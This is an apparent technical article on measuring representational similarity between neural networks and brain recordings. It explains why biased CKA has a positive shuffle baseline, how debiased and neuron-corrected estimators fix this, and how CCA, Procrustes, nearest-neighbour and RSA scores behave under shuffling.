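Even adding noise can make two systems look more alike. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared a language model's responses to 1,024 image captions with an image network's responses to the pictures. They averaged the language model's internal state as it generated text about each caption, then added random noise of equal strength in all directions. Biased CKA rose, although the noise was unrelated to the pictures. The baseline formula accounts for this rise, because such noise spreads variance over more directions and so raises the effective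 dimension. When Wang and colleagues used debiased CKA on shuffled pairs, the noise made no systematic difference.

### Removing the diagonal

The diagonal part of the average numerator is $n-1$ times as large as the off-diagonal part. It accounts for three quarters of the baseline in the four-image example and about 99.9% with 720 images. Each diagonal entry compares a stimulus with itself, so it is positive whatever the system has learned. Off-diagonal entries can be positive or negative, so their products mostly cancel after a shuffle.

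*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) explains why the diagonal of the Gram matrices should be left out of the estimate. HSIC is meant to estimate an average over two stimuli drawn independently from all possible stimuli, such as all natural images, so the two are practically never the same image. In a finite experiment, however, the sum over all entries of the Gram matrices pairs every image with itself once, and the contribution of these self-pairings shrinks only as $1/n$.

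Smilde and colleagues also traced the problem to the diagonal. Their modified RV coefficient uses the ordinary formula but sets the diagonal entries of both centred Gram matrices to zero in the numerator and denominator. They tested it on simulated tables with 20 rows and 100 columns each, gradually increasing the correlation between the tables. According to Josse and Holmes, the ordinary coefficient ranged only from 0.85 to 0.99, while the modified one ranged from 0 to 1.

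Mayer and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that the modified coefficient is still biased. As the derivation above shows, the off-diagonal entries left after removing the diagonal add up to a negative number in both matrices, and the product of two negative averages is positive. In the four-image example, the average over all 24 orders falls from 0.33 to 0.14, not to zero. But with 720 stimuli of similar response strength and effective dimensions of 100, the remaining baseline is only about 0.0002. The modified coefficient did well in the simulation by Murphy and colleagues for the same reason. Its main limitation in practice is that it covers only the linear kernel.

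### The unbiased estimator and debiased CKA

Song and colleagues derived an estimator of HSIC that removes the rest of the bias and works with any kernel. It averages only over sets of distinct stimuli, so no image is ever paired with itself. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the Gram matrices before centring, with their diagonals set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. Then, for more than three stimuli,

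$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries. The other two terms provide the centring, without the self-pairings that ordinary centring would bring back.

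An equivalent form makes the effect of a shuffle easier to see. Székely and Rizzo introduced it for distance matrices in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013), under the name U-centring. The diagonal of the U-centred matrix $K^U$ is zero, and its other entries are

$$K^U_{ij}=\tilde K_{ij}-\frac{r_i+r_j}{n-2}+\frac{T}{(n-1)(n-2)},$$

where $r_i$ is the sum of row $i$ of $\tilde K$ and $T$ is the sum of all its entries. The "U" stands for the unbiased estimate that such matrices give, as *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (2014) explains. The same paper proves that this estimate, for distances, is also a U-statistic, an average over sets of distinct observations. Kornblith and colleagues adopted U-centring in a later version of their paper on CKA, which gives debiased CKA:

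$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}K^U_{ij}L^U_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}(K^U_{ij})^2\,\sum_{i\ne j}(L^U_{ij})^2}}.$$

The score computed from $K^U$ and $L^U$ averages exactly zero over all shuffles. Each row of these matrices sums to zero, as in an ordinary centred matrix, but their diagonals are also zero, so the off-diagonal entries alone sum to zero. A shuffle reorders the rows and columns of $L^U$ without changing its values, so on average each off-diagonal entry of $K^U$ multiplies the mean off-diagonal entry of $L^U$, which is zero. The numerator therefore averages zero, and because the denominator is the same in every shuffle, so does the score. This result doesn't depend on the number of columns, the effective dimension or the distribution of the responses.

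### Negative values and noise

A score can average zero only if some of its values are negative, and debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1. In the four-image example, four of the 24 orders score 1, four score 0.88, four score −0.04, eight score −0.5 and four score −0.85. These average exactly zero, but individual scores are unreliable. For example, the order 1, 3, −3, −1 scores 1 although its correlation with the original responses is only 0.6.

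The scatter shrinks quickly as the number of stimuli grows. Bavaud's variance formula implies that debiased scores of unrelated systems have a standard deviation of roughly $\sqrt2/n$ if no small group of stimuli dominates the responses. That is 0.07 for 20 stimuli, 0.014 for 100 and 0.002 for 720. A debiased CKA of 0.02 is therefore well within the range of chance for 100 stimuli but about ten standard deviations from zero for 720. This calculation leaves out the additional uncertainty from recording noise and the choice of stimuli.

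A small negative score usually means no detectable similarity, but researchers should still report it unchanged. Replacing negative scores with zero before averaging over participants would leave only the upward errors and create a new positive baseline.

Strictly, "unbiased" describes the HSIC estimator, not CKA. Debiased CKA is a ratio of estimates, and as Chun and colleagues note, a ratio of unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased. The exact zero after a full shuffle therefore does not guarantee that debiased CKA gives the right value when the systems are related.

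### Recording only some of the neurons

Chun and colleagues identified a larger error that debiasing leaves in place. An experimenter usually records a small sample of the neurons in a brain area. When CKA's denominator compares a system with itself, every recorded neuron meets itself, much as every stimulus meets itself on the diagonal of the Gram matrix. These self-pairings inflate the denominator and lower the score. The numerator escapes the problem, because the two systems have no neurons in common. On average, debiased CKA is approximately

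$$\text{true CKA}\times\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}},$$

where $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ are the numbers of recorded neurons and $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the effective dimensions of the full populations. If both populations have an effective dimension of 100 and the experimenter records 50 neurons from each, perfectly aligned populations score only 0.34. With 1,000 neurons from each they score 0.91.

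A shuffle control can't reveal this error. The error multiplies the true similarity by a factor, and after a full shuffle the true similarity is zero, so the baseline is zero however few neurons the experimenter recorded. Murphy and colleagues concluded from the random-matrix simulation that debiased CKA isn't sensitive to the number of columns. Chun and colleagues raise the related objection that the simulation covers only the case in which the true CKA is zero. Debiased CKA gives the right answer in that case because it corrects for the limited number of stimuli, not for the number of neurons.

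Chun and colleagues built an estimator that also leaves out the pairings of a neuron with itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys that had viewed thousands of natural images, with 1,046 electrodes in one and 960 in the other, across three stages of the visual system (V1, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, or IT). They first compared separate sets of electrodes from the same area of the same animal, where the true CKA should be 1. Biased and debiased CKA were both well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes.

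The new estimator gave a similarity between the two monkeys of about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. Late network layers matched IT less well than early layers matched V1, but the monkeys also resembled each other less in IT, by a similar factor, so the weaker match doesn't by itself show that networks are poorer models of IT. The three estimators agreed closely only for V1. For V4 and IT, the older estimates were still changing when Chun and colleagues used every available electrode.

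Debiased CKA can therefore still favour larger brain areas. If the underlying effective dimension is 100, the formula gives a 22% reduction in score for an area with 154 recorded units and a 4% reduction for one with 1,049. These are the voxel counts of the face area and primary visual cortex above, though the formula fits electrodes better than voxels, because each voxel averages over many neurons and a scan covers an area rather than sampling it at random.

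Whether to apply the neuron correction depends on whether the columns are a sample from a larger population or the whole system. Gröger and colleagues compared the estimators on simulated tables with a shared signal and independent noise in each column. The estimator of Chun and colleagues stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA, and its scores varied widely when there was no signal. A likely reason is that it removes noise specific to one column as sampling error. That assumption is sensible when a hundred electrodes stand in for millions of neurons. When a researcher has recorded every unit of a network layer, debiased CKA is the better choice because activity specific to one unit is part of what the layer represents.

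## The test on brain recordings: fMRI and MEG against two vision networks

Brain recordings tend to have few stimuli and many noisy columns, which raises the shuffle baseline of biased CKA. In a 2024 workshop paper, Murphy and colleagues made the shuffle control explicit for CKA in neuroscience and measured how much of a typical network-to-brain score that baseline accounts for. They note that researchers kept publishing results with biased CKA even though a debiased version already existed. They also note that several groups using CKA on brain data, including Dapello and colleagues in their work on monkey-trained networks, do not say which version they used.

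### Three versions of the brain data

The recordings come from THINGS, a public collection of object photographs and brain responses to them. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) describe two experiments in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*. Three people saw 8,740 photographs of 720 kinds of object in an fMRI scanner. Four other people saw 22,448 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which uses sensors around the head to record the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. MEG follows a response over milliseconds but locates it less precisely than fMRI. Each photograph appeared once, except for a small test set that was repeated in all twelve sessions.

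Murphy and colleagues used one photograph per kind of object, so their fMRI tables have 720 rows and their MEG tables have 1,854. For fMRI, they compared twelve brain areas one at a time, from V1 to areas that respond to faces, scenes and bodies. The smallest area had 60 voxels in one participant, and the largest had 1,104. For MEG, they used data from three of the four participants and 39 sensors at the back of the head, near visual cortex. In the main comparison, they averaged each sensor's signal from 100 to 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared.

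The two networks were ResNet-18 and CORnet-S, both trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. CORnet-S has four blocks named after stages of the visual system, and it scored highest in its family on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks match brain data.

For each layer, Murphy and colleagues computed biased and debiased CKA with the brain data in its original order, with its rows shuffled, and with random numbers in its place. Shuffling the rows preserves the correlations between voxels, while substituting random numbers preserves only the number of rows and columns. They repeated the shuffled and random conditions five times per participant and averaged the fifteen results.

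### A small signal on a large offset

| Brain data | Biased CKA, fMRI | Debiased CKA, fMRI | Biased CKA, MEG | Debiased CKA, MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | slightly above shuffled | small, positive in some areas | same as shuffled | about 0 |
| Rows shuffled | well above 0 | about 0 | above 0 | about 0 |
| Random numbers | high | about 0 | above 0 | about 0 |

Most of the biased fMRI score remained after the shuffle. The vertical axes of the CORnet-S plots extend to about 0.3, so the biased scores there are at most about 0.3. With 720 photographs, a shuffled score of 0.1 requires effective dimensions with a geometric mean of about 72, and a score of 0.2 requires 144. These values are plausible for noisy voxels and a network layer, though Murphy and colleagues did not report the effective dimensions.

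They did notice that the gap between the intact and shuffled scores was roughly as large as the debiased score. There is a simple reason. If all photographs evoke responses of equal strength, the definitions of the two measures give

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{s-b}{\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{\beta_x}{n-1}\right)\left(1-\frac{\beta_y}{n-1}\right)}},$$

where $s$ is the intact biased score, $b$ its shuffle baseline, and $\beta_x$ and $\beta_y$ the effective dimensions. For 720 photographs and effective dimensions of 100, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to a debiased score of 0.058. Biased CKA therefore responds to the pairing almost as strongly as debiased CKA does. Murphy and colleagues write of its "undesirable lack of sensitivity to stimuli-driven neural responses", which is too strong. The real trouble is that the response sits on an offset several times its size, and nobody can tell the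 two apart from a single score.

Five shuffles per participant are enough to measure the offset. At these sizes a single shuffled score varies by about 0.002, so the mean of five is accurate to about 0.001. Five shuffles are too few for a significance test, because an intact score would rank first among six values one time in six by chance. Murphy and colleagues give no p-values, so readers have to judge the smaller debiased scores by eye.

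The debiased scores were low even in V1. Murphy and colleagues suspect that 720 photographs were too few, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, because debiasing removes the systematic effect of the number of stimuli. More photographs would make the score steadier without raising it. Noise in the single presentations, however, would lower it. Hebart and colleagues estimate that a perfect model could explain up to 80% of the variance in early visual cortex responses averaged over twelve presentations. If the noise is independent between presentations, about 25% of the variance in the same voxels is explainable for a single presentation. If the noise also spreads over the same directions as the signal, debiased CKA on single presentations is a quarter of its noise-free value.

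The repeated test photographs would give cleaner responses, but the fMRI test set has only 100 of them, and chance scatter with 100 photographs is about seven times as large as with 720. Another option is to average the responses to all twelve photographs of each object, provided the network's responses are averaged over the same twelve. That comparison would be about kinds of object rather than individual images.

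### Which layer matches which area

Neuroscientists have repeatedly found that early visual areas resemble the early layers of vision networks and that later areas resemble later layers. Murphy and colleagues recovered this pattern only with debiased CKA. Biased CKA instead rose from layer to layer in both networks, whether or not the brain data had been shuffled.

A rise that remains after shuffling must come from the baseline, which for a fixed brain area grows with the square root of the layer's effective dimension. Murphy and colleagues attribute the inflation to the number of columns relative to rows, but this explanation does not fit ResNet-18 well. At the standard image size, the network's first layer produces about 800,000 numbers per photograph and its last convolutional block about 25,000. If those numbers were independent noise, the baseline would be about 1% lower in the last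 block than in the first layer. A rising baseline suggests that the wide early layers have a smaller effective dimension than the later ones, probably because a few broad properties of a photograph, such as its contrast, account for much of the variance in the early layers.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that V1 matches an early layer with a true gap of 0.05 and a baseline of 0.10, and a late layer with a true gap of 0.02 and a baseline of 0.16. Biased CKA is then 0.15 for the early layer and 0.18 for the late one, so the late layer appears to be the better model of V1.

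The public data could also be used to test the baseline formula. Since the baseline is a product of one term for the area and one for the layer, the shuffled curves of all twelve areas should have the same shape across layers and differ only in height. A face area and V1 would then appear to prefer the same layers, regardless of what each area responds to.

Biased CKA does not always hide the match between brain areas and network layers. Chun and colleagues compared the same two networks with electrode recordings from monkeys that had viewed THINGS photographs. Every estimator they tried, including biased CKA, matched V1 to early layers and the inferior temporal cortex to late ones. That comparison used 1,000 photographs and a sixteenth of the electrodes, at most 65 across three brain areas. With so few electrodes, the baseline against a layer with an effective dimension of 100 is below 0.08.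 The failure in the fMRI data therefore depended on the size and noise of the tables. Another study with biased CKA may well have ranked its layers correctly, but readers cannot tell without a shuffle control.

### No visible alignment in MEG

In the MEG data, biased CKA was the same for intact and shuffled rows, and debiased CKA was about zero for both. The analysis may have been too weak to detect what the MEG signal and the networks share.

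The MEG signal does contain information about the photographs. Hebart and colleagues trained classifiers to use it to tell pairs of test photographs apart, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy peaked about 100 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, which is when the time window used by Murphy and colleagues begins, and approached 70 to 80% in the two best participants. The three participants chosen at random for the CKA study included only one of these two.

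The classifiers had an advantage, because Hebart and colleagues had shown each test photograph twelve times. They estimated that up to 70% of the variance in twelve-presentation averages was explainable, which corresponds to about 16% for a single presentation. Murphy and colleagues used single presentations and cleaned the signal in one way. They filtered it, subtracted the level before each photograph and dropped one faulty sensor, but did not search for other bad sensors or bad stretches of recording. They expect other processing to improve the chance of finding alignment.

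A significance test might find alignment in these data even though the plotted scores look close to zero. With 1,854 photographs, the standard deviation of debiased CKA by chance is about 0.0008, so a score of 0.005 would be about six standard deviations from zero but still hard to see on an axis that runs to 0.3.

The 200 photographs shown repeatedly during MEG could serve as a positive control. A researcher could average the responses to half of each photograph's presentations, average the other half separately, and compute debiased CKA between the two tables. If the two halves do not resemble each other, no network can be expected to resemble them. A clearly positive score would show that the sensors and the measure are adequate for averaged responses. A low score between brain and network would then more likely reflect single-presentation noise or a real difference between the two.

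Murphy and colleagues also kept one network layer fixed and widened the time window, this time treating every sensor at every time step as a separate column. At 200 samples a second, 50 milliseconds gives about 390 columns and 500 milliseconds about 3,900. By the baseline formula, this change alone doubles biased CKA for random numbers. Real MEG signals change smoothly, so neighbouring samples are nearly identical and the effective dimension should grow more slowly. Even so, a rise in biased CKA as the window widens is poor evidence that later brain activity adds to the match.

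### Partial shuffles in V1 and a scene area

In an appendix, Murphy and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the fMRI rows and compared them with the first three layers of ResNet-18. They chose one brain area for each outcome of the main experiment: V1, where debiased CKA had been positive, and the left parahippocampal place area (PPA), a scene-responsive area where it had been near zero. As the shuffled share grew from 0% to 100%, the scores fell gradually for V1, while both versions of CKA stayed flat for the PPA.

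They picked the areas after seeing the intact and fully shuffled scores, so they already knew the two ends of each curve. The appendix is a useful check that the code gives sensible results between those ends, but it adds little independent evidence of alignment.

Mismatching photographs and responses lowers the biased CKA score for V1, so some of that score must come from stimulus-driven similarity. The fall is easy to miss because the intact score is only 0.15 and the baseline is 0.10. The excess over baseline is expected to shrink with the square of the fraction of rows still matched, which puts the score at about 0.11 when half the rows are shuffled. Debiased CKA would fall from about 0.06 to zero, which looks dramatic even though the two curves describe nearly the same loss.

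Debiased CKA was also flat for the PPA, so there may have been nothing to detect. The flat biased CKA curve therefore cannot support Murphy and colleagues' view that biased CKA "is not sensitive to stimuli-driven activity". Hebart and colleagues found that the PPA responded more to large objects than to small ones, so its activity does depend on the photographs. But the first layers of a vision network respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, and the PPA may have little in common with them.

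Stronger evidence against biased CKA would be a brain area and a network layer for which shuffling clearly lowers debiased CKA but leaves biased CKA unchanged. Murphy and colleagues report no such pair. Given the relation between the two scores, one could arise only if at least one table had an effective dimension close to $n-1$, as very wide tables of independent noise do. Biased CKA falls visibly with shuffling in V1, so neither V1 nor the early layers have an effective dimension that high.

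### The "generalized neural response"

Murphy and colleagues suggest that biased CKA was so high after a full shuffle because it has two components. One reflects true responses to the stimuli, and the other reflects the general structure of neural data, such as "prototypical fMRI responses to image viewing". On this account, debiased CKA detects only the first.

The shuffle is a sound way to divide the score into two parts, but the second part shouldn't be described as a prototypical response. Centring removes any fixed pattern that appears with every photograph. CKA also can't detect a characteristic arrangement of activity across the voxels, because rotating the voxel space scrambles the arrangement without changing the score.

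A third possibility is a typical pattern that is stronger for some photographs than for others. Centring doesn't remove this variation, but the variation lowers the shuffled score. Suppose a brain area has 100 directions of equal variance, and we add a common pattern whose variance equals that of all 100 together. The effective dimension drops from 100 to about 4. Against a network layer with an effective dimension of 50, the baseline for 720 photographs drops from about 0.10 to 0.02. If the pattern's strength also followed something in the photographs that the network responds to, such as contrast, the intact score could rise. That rise would depend on the pairing and disappear in the shuffle, so it can't explain the score that remains after shuffling.

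Josse and Holmes's baseline formula has no term for whether the data came from a brain or whether the two systems have similar structure, so under that formula neither adds a further component to the baseline.

To further support their hypothesis, Murphy and colleagues generated random data in which each voxel had the mean and standard deviation of a real voxel. Biased CKA for these data was indistinguishable from its value for standard random numbers, but its value for the shuffled brain data was different. They conclude that the shuffled data still contain a neural pattern that affects biased CKA.

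The effective-dimension account predicts both results. Matching the means has no effect because centring removes them, and matching the standard deviations usually has very little. A table the size of the first participant's V1, filled with independent noise of equal variance, has an effective dimension of about 426. If the variances instead differ between voxels, with a standard deviation of half their mean, the effective dimension is about 387. Biased CKA would then fall by 5%, which is hard to see on a plot. The matched noise would look clearly different from pure noise only if a few voxels had far larger variances than the rest.

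The matched noise lacks correlation between voxels. Neighbouring voxels share blood supply, noise and often function, so real fMRI data concentrate their variance in fewer directions than independent noise does. If the correlations reduced the effective dimension of V1 from 426 to 30, its shuffled score would be about a quarter of the score for random numbers. In this sense biased CKA does depend on the structure of neural data, but more structure lowers the score, which is the opposite of what one would expect of a detector. Murphy and colleagues observe that biased CKA rises as data look more like unstructured noise.

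### Surrogate data with the same covariance

The test did not include surrogate data with the full covariance of the voxels but no neural origin, a condition between the matched noise and the shuffled recordings. If a generalised neural response contributes to the score, shuffled recordings should score higher than this surrogate. If effective dimension is the whole explanation, the average scores should be equal.

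Such data are easy to make with a singular value decomposition, which writes the centred brain table as $Y=USV^\top$. Here $V$ holds patterns across voxels, $S$ their strengths, and $U$ how much of each pattern each photograph evoked. The researcher replaces $U$ with random columns that are perpendicular to one another, have length 1 and each sum to zero, then multiplies the three matrices. The new table has exactly the same voxel covariance as the original, but its rows are unrelated to any photograph or brain response.

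Replacing $U$ avoids the small error introduced by drawing fresh random rows from a normal distribution with the measured covariance. A finite draw never reproduces the covariance exactly, and the extra unevenness reduces the effective dimension. With 720 rows, an effective dimension of 100 falls to about 88 and biased CKA drops by 6%, which someone could mistake for a neural contribution of the same size.

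The outcome is hardly in doubt, because Bavaud's average over random rotations of the responses covers this surrogate and equals the average over shuffles. An even simpler check, without a surrogate, is to compute the two effective dimensions, put them into the baseline formula, and compare the result with the mean shuffled score for each area and layer. Anyone can do this, because Murphy and colleagues have released their code and the THINGS recordings are public. A difference of more than about 0.001 from the mean of five shuffles would more likely come from a mistake in the shuffling than from the brain responses.

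## How measures other than CKA respond to shuffling

Biased CKA stays positive after a full shuffle, but it falls when the shuffle breaks a real match. Some other similarity measures can't fall under a shuffle, while RSA averages exactly zero over all shuffles. These responses differ because each measure uses the rows of the two tables differently.

### Distances between whole distributions

Some measures compare the overall distribution of responses in each system without using the pairing. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applied one of these, the sliced Wasserstein distance, to five models that place texts and videos in a shared space. The calculation projects the text and video vectors onto a random direction, sorts each set of projections by size, and takes the squared differences between the two sorted lists. It averages these over 1,024 directions and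 takes the square root. Sorting discards the row order, so shuffling the videos does not change the distance.

A measure that ignores how the stimuli are paired gives exactly the same score on every shuffle, whereas the score of a measure that uses the pairing normally varies a little between shuffles, even when the two systems are unrelated. If the score never changes, the researcher should suspect the measure before drawing conclusions about the data.

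A distance that ignores pairing can still correlate with performance on a task that depends on pairing. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues tested how well each combination of a text layer and a video layer could retrieve the right video for a text. They scored retrieval from 0 to 1, and the score was higher when the right video came near the top of the first ten results. In eight of ten combinations of model and benchmark, a smaller distance went with better retrieval. The median rank correlation was −0.69 on one benchmark and −0.77 on the other.

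Much of this association arose because both quantities change with depth in the network. The mean correlation weakened from −0.51 to −0.28 once Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues accounted for the positions of the layers. The layer pair with the smallest distance was also never the best one for retrieval. This is possible because two sets of vectors can overlap almost perfectly while each text lies next to the wrong video. On average, retrieval scores were 0.2994 below the best pair's for the pair with the smallest distance, but only 0.0097 below for the models' default outputs.

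### CCA and regression with too many columns

CCA and regression use the pairing, but their scores stop depending on it when a table has too many columns. Suppose a researcher predicts a voxel's responses to $n$ images from the units of a network layer. After centring, each column is a list of $n$ numbers that sum to zero. The first $n-1$ numbers determine the last, so all such lists form a space of $n-1$ dimensions. If the layer has $n-1$ linearly independent columns, weighted sums of them can produce every list in that space, including the voxel's responses in any order. The regression therefore explains 100% of the variance whether or not the responses are shuffled.

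Shuffling the voxel's responses produces another list that sums to zero, so the regression fits it perfectly too. The same argument applies to CCA. The first table can exactly reproduce any weighted sum of the second table's columns, so all the canonical correlations equal 1 however the stimuli are ordered.

The problem starts well before this limit. A random order spreads a voxel's variance evenly, on average, over the $n-1$ dimensions, and a regression on $r$ independent columns captures $r$ of them. The average share of variance explained after a full shuffle is therefore

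$$\frac{r}{n-1}.$$

For 720 images, the shuffled baseline is 0.21 when the predictors are the 154 voxels of the face area and 1 when they are the 1,049 voxels of primary visual cortex. The mean squared canonical correlation has the same baseline, where $r$ is the number of independent columns in the wider table.

The largest canonical correlations can reach 1 with even fewer columns. If two layers each have 400 independent columns, each layer's columns span a 400-dimensional subspace of the same 719-dimensional space. The two subspaces must share at least 81 dimensions, so at least 81 canonical correlations equal 1 however the stimuli are paired.

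This seems to conflict with simulations by Gröger and colleagues, in which mean CCA on independent noise peaked when the number of columns was close to the number of stimuli and then fell as the tables grew wider. The likely reason is that mean CCA, in the formula that Kornblith and colleagues give, divides the sum of the correlations by the number of columns. With 1,024 stimuli and 2,048 columns per table, there are 1,023 correlations of 1, and dividing by 2,048 gives 0.50. The score would still be 0.50 after any shuffle, so the drop doesn't mean that CCA has become sensitive to pairing again. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that matter more in the original table, divides by the sum of its weights and so approached 1 in the same simulations.

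One remedy, called SVCCA, is to reduce each table to its main directions of variance before running CCA. Its effect depends on how many directions the researcher keeps. The usual rule, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), is to keep enough to explain 99% of the variance. With noisy brain data, that can mean keeping nearly all of them, and the fit is perfect again. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) instead keeps the top ten from each table. For 720 images, this gives a baseline of 10/719, or 0.014, for the mean squared correlation. However, the score then misses any agreement in the discarded directions.

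### Scoring on held-out stimuli

For regression, the better remedy is to fit the weights on some stimuli and score the predictions on others. If the researcher shuffles the rows before fitting, the regression may still fit the training stimuli perfectly, but its weights reflect chance matches that don't recur in new stimuli. The correlation between predicted and actual responses to those new stimuli therefore averages about zero.

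Held-out explained variance usually has a negative baseline, because useless predictions do worse than always guessing the mean. With 100 predictors of independent, normally distributed noise and 600 training stimuli, ordinary least squares gives an average of about −0.20. Ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero, brings the baseline closer to zero. A researcher who expects shuffled data to score zero might mistake the negative score for a coding error.

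RSA needs the same precaution if the researcher adjusts the model to fit the brain data, for example by weighting a network's features. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, fit such weights on one set of participants and stimuli and test them on another. They also leave out every dissimilarity between a fitting stimulus and a test stimulus. This procedure requires a lot of data, but it allows a fair comparison between models with different numbers of adjustable weights.

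### Procrustes

Procrustes analysis can only rotate or reflect a table, so it can't fit every order perfectly in the way that regression can. It can still choose the rotation that makes the most of accidental covariances. In the form that Josse and Holmes give, the Procrustes coefficient is equal to

$$\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert Y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values, which here measure how strongly the two tables vary together along matched directions. The coefficient is 1 when one table is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

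Its baseline follows from the same accidental covariances that inflate biased CKA. By Gröger and colleagues' result for independent noise with unit variance, their squares add up to $d^2/(n-1)$ on average when both tables have $d$ columns. This sum is shared among $d$ singular values, so a typical singular value of the covariance table is about $\sqrt{d/(n-1)}$. Because the values are unequal, their mean is somewhat lower, and the coefficient for unrelated noise is about

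$$0.85\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-1}}$$

when there are many more stimuli than columns. For 1,001 stimuli and 40 columns per table, that is 0.17, compared with 0.04 for biased CKA. The Procrustes coefficient is higher partly because of its scale. With one column per table it equals the absolute correlation, while CKA equals the squared correlation. Gröger and colleagues describe the Procrustes baseline as growing in proportion to $d/n$, which fits the square of this coefficient better than the coefficient itself.

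The Procrustes coefficient doesn't square the covariances, so as more stimuli are shuffled, it should fall in a roughly straight line until it nears its baseline, whereas CKA is expected to fall along a steeper curve.

Some researchers instead report a score based on Procrustes distance. Gröger and colleagues divide the distance by the size of one table and subtract the result from 1. If the two tables have the same overall size, this score is −0.41 when the Procrustes coefficient is 0 and reaches 0 only when the coefficient is 0.5, so a score of 0 does not indicate chance-level similarity.

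Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues fit the rotation to 80% of the text-video pairs and measure the remaining mismatch on the other 20%, so that accidental matches in the fitted pairs don't lower the error. This error is still not zero for shuffled pairs, so the researcher has to compare the error for the real pairs with the errors for shuffled pairs.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

Neighbour overlap has a small baseline, $k/(n-1)$, that doesn't depend on the number of columns. This is the probability, after a full shuffle, that any particular neighbour in the first system is also on the second system's list. Gröger and colleagues' proof assumes independent data, but the average overlap across all shuffles of any two tables is also exactly $k/(n-1)$, even if a few stimuli are neighbours of many others, because every list still has $k$ entries.

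With 10 neighbours and 1,024 stimuli, the baseline is about 0.01. It rises to 0.10 with 100 neighbours, or with 10 neighbours and only 101 stimuli. Researchers choose the number of neighbours, $k$, unlike the width of a network, so they can keep it the same in every comparison. If the overlaps for different stimuli were independent, scores for unrelated systems with 10 neighbours and 1,024 stimuli would have a standard deviation of only about 0.001.

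Small changes in the definition can raise the baseline a lot. Gröger and colleagues also use cycle-kNN, which counts a stimulus as matched if at least one of its neighbours in one system has that stimulus among its neighbours in the other. With $k=10$, each stimulus has ten chances to match, so the baseline for 1,024 stimuli is about 0.09, even though they call the measure stricter than mutual nearest neighbours because it requires a round trip.

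The idea of counting shared neighbours is much older than its use on neural networks. Josse and Holmes trace it to work in the 1960s on whether cases of diseases such as leukaemia occurred in epidemics. The researchers made one graph linking cases that were close in time and another linking cases that were close in space, then counted the links that appeared in both. Friedman and Rafsky developed a test based on nearest neighbours in 1983. Because their test ignores large distances, it can detect relationships that a linear measure misses, but Josse and Holmes expect it to have less power for simple, steadily increasing relationships. Two representations can therefore have low neighbour overlap but still agree on broad structure.

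### RSA and noise from the same session

RSA has a shuffle baseline of zero because it correlates dissimilarities. A correlation subtracts the mean from each set of values, so each system's centred dissimilarities sum to zero and their products average to zero over all shuffles, as in debiased CKA. The same is true of rank correlation. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA stayed near zero however wide the tables were.

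The correlation between two dissimilarity matrices averages zero after a full shuffle because it subtracts each matrix's mean. Cosine similarity, which Schütt and colleagues list as another common way to compare dissimilarity matrices, leaves the means in. If all the dissimilarities are positive and their standard deviation is a fifth of their mean in both systems, the cosine averages 0.96 after a full shuffle.

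A researcher also has to shuffle the stimuli rather than the list of dissimilarities. Moving one stimulus changes all $n-1$ dissimilarities that involve it, so the dissimilarities are not independent. With 720 images there are 258,840 pairs, and shuffling their dissimilarities one by one would make the chance variation look far too small. Josse and Holmes give the same warning about shuffling the entries of a Gram matrix.

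RSA can give a high score that doesn't come from the stimuli, even when its baseline is zero. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, analysed fMRI data from a decision-making task with 16 states, some of which tended to follow certain others. RSA in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, grouped the states in a way that matched the structure of the task. They replaced the recordings with random noise and repeated the analysis. The similarities between states in the noise explained 84% of the variance in the similarities from the real data.

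The structure came from the way researchers estimate fMRI responses. The blood signal takes about six seconds to peak, so responses to successive events overlap, and researchers use regression to separate them. The regression also divides the noise among the estimates, so errors are correlated between states that occur close together. Slow drift in the fMRI signal adds to these correlations.

A full shuffle doesn't expose this artefact. Suppose a researcher uses the same sequence of events to estimate responses in two brain regions that contain only noise. Both dissimilarity matrices will reflect that sequence, so their RSA score will be high. Shuffling the states in one region breaks the match between the two artefacts, and the score falls to zero. The curve looks just like one for two regions that really represent the states similarly.

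Fluctuations that spread across the brain have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the dissimilarity matrices of different visual areas were very similar when they came from the same trials, but not when they came from separate trials. A neural network has no scanner noise, so comparing a network with a brain is safer, unless the experiment shows similar images close together in time. The network would then represent those images similarly, and the noise would make the measured brain responses to them similar too.

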